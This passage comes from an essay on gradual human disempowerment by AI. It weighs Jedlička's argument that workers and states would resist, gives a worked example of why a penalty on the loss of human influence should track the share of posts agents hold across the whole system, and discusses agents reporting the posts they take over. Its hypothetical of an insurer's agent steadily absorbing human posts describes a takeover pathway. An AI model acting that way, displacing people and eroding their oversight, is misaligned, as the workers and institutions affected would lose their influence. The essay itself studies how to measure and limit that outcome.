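Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would give up their influence so quietly. The paper criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to protest power looms, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI and demanded protective rules. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

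Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party has tight control over how companies deploy AI. If countries do diverge, there may be no single worldwide decline of the kind *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. Jedlička adds that people can react to advanced AI before it arrives. The paper calls this a "social singularity" if their reaction is strong enough to change how the technology is developed or used.

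These points make a smooth, uniform decline less likely, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct impact, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. By then, workers might have lost much of their bargaining power. The handlers can threaten to strike while the insurer needs them, but not after the agent has taken the tenth post. If people's ability to resist keeps institutions responsive, that is a reason to count displacement early, while they still have that ability.

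Penalizing each agent separately would be a poor way to account for the loss of human influence. Suppose this loss grows with the square of the share of all posts that agents hold, from 0 when they hold none to 1 when they hold all. The first 1% of posts then adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the loss, while the last 1% adds 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, about 200 times as much. If each agent were penalized only for what its own takeover added, the penalty would be almost zero for the first agents and largest for the last ones, when people had little influence left to protect.

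Competition would also limit what one restrained agent could achieve. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that decision-makers who resist replacing people will lose out to those who do not. If the insurer's agent declined the ten posts, the insurer might lose customers to a cheaper rival, and the handlers could lose their jobs anyway. Rules or taxes that applied to every insurer would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

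The measurements could still help whoever sets those rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for better ways to track human influence, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* requires the government to observe how much each firm automates. Agents could report every post they took over, even if the penalty never changed what they did. The starting-state baseline would be better for this than the inaction baseline, which would show zero for agents that are each other's backup, even if handlers disappeared from the whole industry.
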